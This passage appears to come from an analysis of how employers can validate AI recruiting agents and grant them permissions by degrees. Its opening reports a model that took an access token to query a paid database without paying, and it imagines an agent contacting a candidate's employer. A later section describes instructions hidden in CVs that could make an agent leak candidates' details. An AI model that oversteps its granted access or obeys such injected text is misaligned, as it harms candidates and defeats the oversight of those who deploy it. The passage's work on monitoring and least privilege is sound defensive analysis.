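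Stronger models also do things nobody asked for. Bot Mutiny describes a case from the same report in which Claude Mythos 5 was helping with a researcher's statistics project. It took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query a database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that a model that can't complete its task works around a restriction instead of stopping. A recruiting agent that did this might contact a candidate's current employer when a reference fails to arrive. The candidate could lose that job before getting an offer, and if the hire turned out well, it would still count as a success in a validity study.

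The employer can estimate how often the agent takes harmful actions by having people read complete records of its runs, but the estimate depends on how many of those actions the readers notice. If readers who would catch every harmful action find none in 3,000 records, the true rate is probably no higher than one in 1,000 runs. If they would catch only half, that limit rises to one in 500.

It is safer to make it impossible for an agent to take actions that its task doesn't require. An agent that can write only to candidates can't contact their employers, however persistent it is. Anthropic responded similarly by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

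### What employers already know about trusting strangers

Employers have always had to give power to people whose actions they can't fully predict. Some of their methods suit agents quite well.

One is the work sample, a trial of part of the job, which an agent can repeat hundreds of times at little cost. The employer can invent vacancies and candidates, so that it knows who is qualified, and add difficulties such as a forged certificate. Existing tests cover only parts of such a trial. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes one benchmark with 50 headhunting tasks and another that tested 21 systems on 691 requests to find people with particular qualities. It warns that completing a search doesn't show that an agent's screening or hiring decisions are related to the job.

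Another is probation, which Utah's staged release of AI prescribing resembles. Real work raises difficulties that an invented test leaves out. But probation works for employees partly because managers know what people are like. A recruiter who has handled 200 candidates sensibly is very unlikely to invent evidence in a murder case the following week, and no manager would think to check for it. An agent's good record is weaker evidence about situations it hasn't met, because its failures can be so unlike a person's.

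Employers can also use evidence from other workplaces, an approach called validity generalisation. In 1977 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter argued that chance explained much of the variation in a test's results between workplaces. Psychologists had thought that every workplace needed its own validity study, because the same test seemed to work in one factory and fail in another. But if a test's true correlation with performance is .30 everywhere, studies of 70 workers each will mostly produce correlations between about .1 and .5. Researchers can pool many studies and subtract the variation expected from chance. If little variation remains, the pooled correlation should hold in a new workplace too.

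The federal Uniform Guidelines, whose future is now in doubt, let an employer rely on a single validation study from another workplace if a job analysis shows that workers in both places do substantially the same main tasks. For an AI agent, the comparison would also have to cover its tools, its instructions and the people it deals with.

In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, recent models had generally become better at distinguishing their successes from their failures on the airline tasks, but not on the general ones, where some of the newest had got worse. This suggests that an agent that recruits shop staff well may not recruit nurses well. Rewording an instruction can also change the results, so evidence from one employer may not apply to another, even if both use the same model for the same kind of vacancy. Evidence should carry over more easily between branches of one company when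 they all use an identical agent than when they rely on human interviewers, because identical software varies much less from branch to branch.

### When an update voids the evidence

Unlike a person who has passed probation, an AI agent can become a different system overnight if its vendor replaces the model behind it. Repeating every study after every update would be impractical and often unnecessary.

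The employer can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and compare their decisions. Suppose the old version was right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the new one decides 30 of them differently. The new version must then be right in at least 920 cases and at most 980. If the bar is 90%, it passes without further checks. If the bar is 94%, the employer needs to check only the 30 cases that changed.

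This shortcut has to protect the measure that matters, because a few changed decisions can shift it a lot. Suppose the benefits office's software correctly flags 95 frauds among 10,000 claimants and wrongly flags 11 honest people. If an update changes only ten decisions, and all ten are new accusations against honest people, the share of flagged claimants who are guilty falls from 90% to 82%.

Vendors may prefer to report that the new scores correlate closely with the old ones, but this evidence has the same weakness as agreement with recruiters. If the old scores correlated at .42 with job performance and at .95 with the new scores, the correlation between the new scores and performance could still be anything from .12 to .68.

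Versions of an agent are harder to compare than versions of scoring software. Because an agent's results vary between runs, the employer should also run the old version twice on the same cases. If the two runs differ in 25 cases, then 30 differences between the old and new versions may be mostly random variation. Stored cases are also of limited use for testing conversation, since a new version may ask questions that the original candidate never answered. The employer can replay a step such as marking a finished interview, but to test how the agent conducts interviews, it needs simulated candidates or another supervised trial.

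Evidence can also go out of date when the model stays the same. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because the databases, tools and data formats an agent uses can change. When an agent gets a new model, a new tool or rewritten instructions, it would be reasonable for the employer to stop relying on the old evidence until it has compared the two versions. A new permission needs its own evidence, because earlier tests don't show how the agent will use it.

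### Applicants who adapt

Applicants change too, partly in response to the software. Many now write their CVs with AI, and *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* warns of a feedback loop in which evaluators come to prefer model-written text.

Suppose the employer hires based on CV scores that correlate with job performance at .42. Half of its 1,000 applicants then start using AI, which raises their scores by one standard deviation. Suitable and unsuitable applicants are equally likely to use it.

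| | Nobody uses AI | Half use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Good hires out of 200 | 147 | 142 |
| Posts that go to the half without AI | 100 | 37 |
| Suitable applicant's chance of a job, without AI | 29% | 12% |
| Suitable applicant's chance of a job, with AI | – | 45% |

The employer makes only five fewer good hires, which it might never notice, but applicants who write their own CVs lose nearly two-thirds of their jobs. A new validity study would find a modest fall in the correlation, from .42 to about .38. So a system could pass a bar based on validity alone despite a large and arbitrary change in who gets hired.

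If everyone used AI and gained equally from it, the ranking would go back to what it was before. But if AI made all the CVs sound alike, the scores would lose much of their value. The employer can check whether writing style affects the score by presenting the same qualifications in several styles.

AI can also add things that aren't true. The review describes an experiment by Takano with 180 runs of a simulated hiring process, in which neither stricter instructions nor a human check removed every subtle unsupported claim. Applicants can also attack the software by hiding instructions in a CV for the model that reads it. Such an instruction might raise a mark in a scoring program, but it could do more damage in an agent with an email account, for example by getting it to send out other candidates' details.

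### Giving permission by degrees

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, completed in September 2026, is the broadest recent attempt to say what evidence a recruiting agent needs. It examines 40 works on AI in recruitment and distinguishes what a system can do from what it is allowed to do. The table gives the highest level of permission each work reported.

| Permission | Works |
|---|---|
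| Observe | 3 |
| Recommend | 27 |
| Prepare an action for a person to approve | 8 |
| Carry out an action | 2 |

The review considers the power to make the final hiring decision separately, and none of the 40 works showed that software could safely hold it. One of the two systems in the last row is the AI interviewer studied by Jabarian and Henkel, but people used its results to make the decisions themselves. The reviewers chose works to show a range of systems, and nobody independently checked their classifications, so the counts don't describe the field as a whole. Still, a vendor who claims that an agent can safely hire and reject people unaided would need to produce evidence that the reviewers did not find.

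The review's main principle is that evidence about a smaller unit can't replace evidence about a larger one. A program that reads CVs correctly may still produce a poor shortlist, and an agent that completes its tasks may still hire people who do the job badly. Combined results can also mislead. The review cites an audit of about 497,000 records from a seven-stage public employment service, where overall parity between groups hid disparities by age and salary.

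Other proposals tie the standard to how independently the agent works. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real use. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but may be unacceptable if it works unaided.

There is a good case for applying the existing bars to agents. A wrongly rejected applicant loses as much whether an agent or a test made the decision, and a vendor shouldn't be able to avoid providing evidence by making its product more complicated. The number of good hires, the loss from each error and the comparison with the best available procedure still make sense for an agent, as long as the employer measures them over complete runs.

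The argument against using the same bars for agents is that they cover only decisions, while an agent can do anything its permissions allow. Even perfect hiring decisions, for example, would not show whom else the agent might email. A good record of recommending actions also doesn't show how an agent will behave when it carries them out, because a person was there to stop the bad recommendations.

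Each argument is right about a different part of the agent's work. For hiring and rejecting people, the employer should demand at least what it would demand of any other system. For everything else, the employer should grant only the permissions the task needs, starting with actions that can be undone. The agent could search the database and draft emails early, because a person can repeat a bad search or delete a bad draft. Sending emails should require a record of error-free runs. Rejecting people unaided should require evidence about how rejected candidates would have performed, which is the hardest evidence to get.

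Companies can also withdraw permissions they have given an AI agent. The job site Indeed offered job seekers a tool that applied for jobs for them. It has paused the version that submitted applications automatically and kept the one in which people check each draft first. Indeed attributed the change to feedback, and nothing suggests that an accident prompted it.
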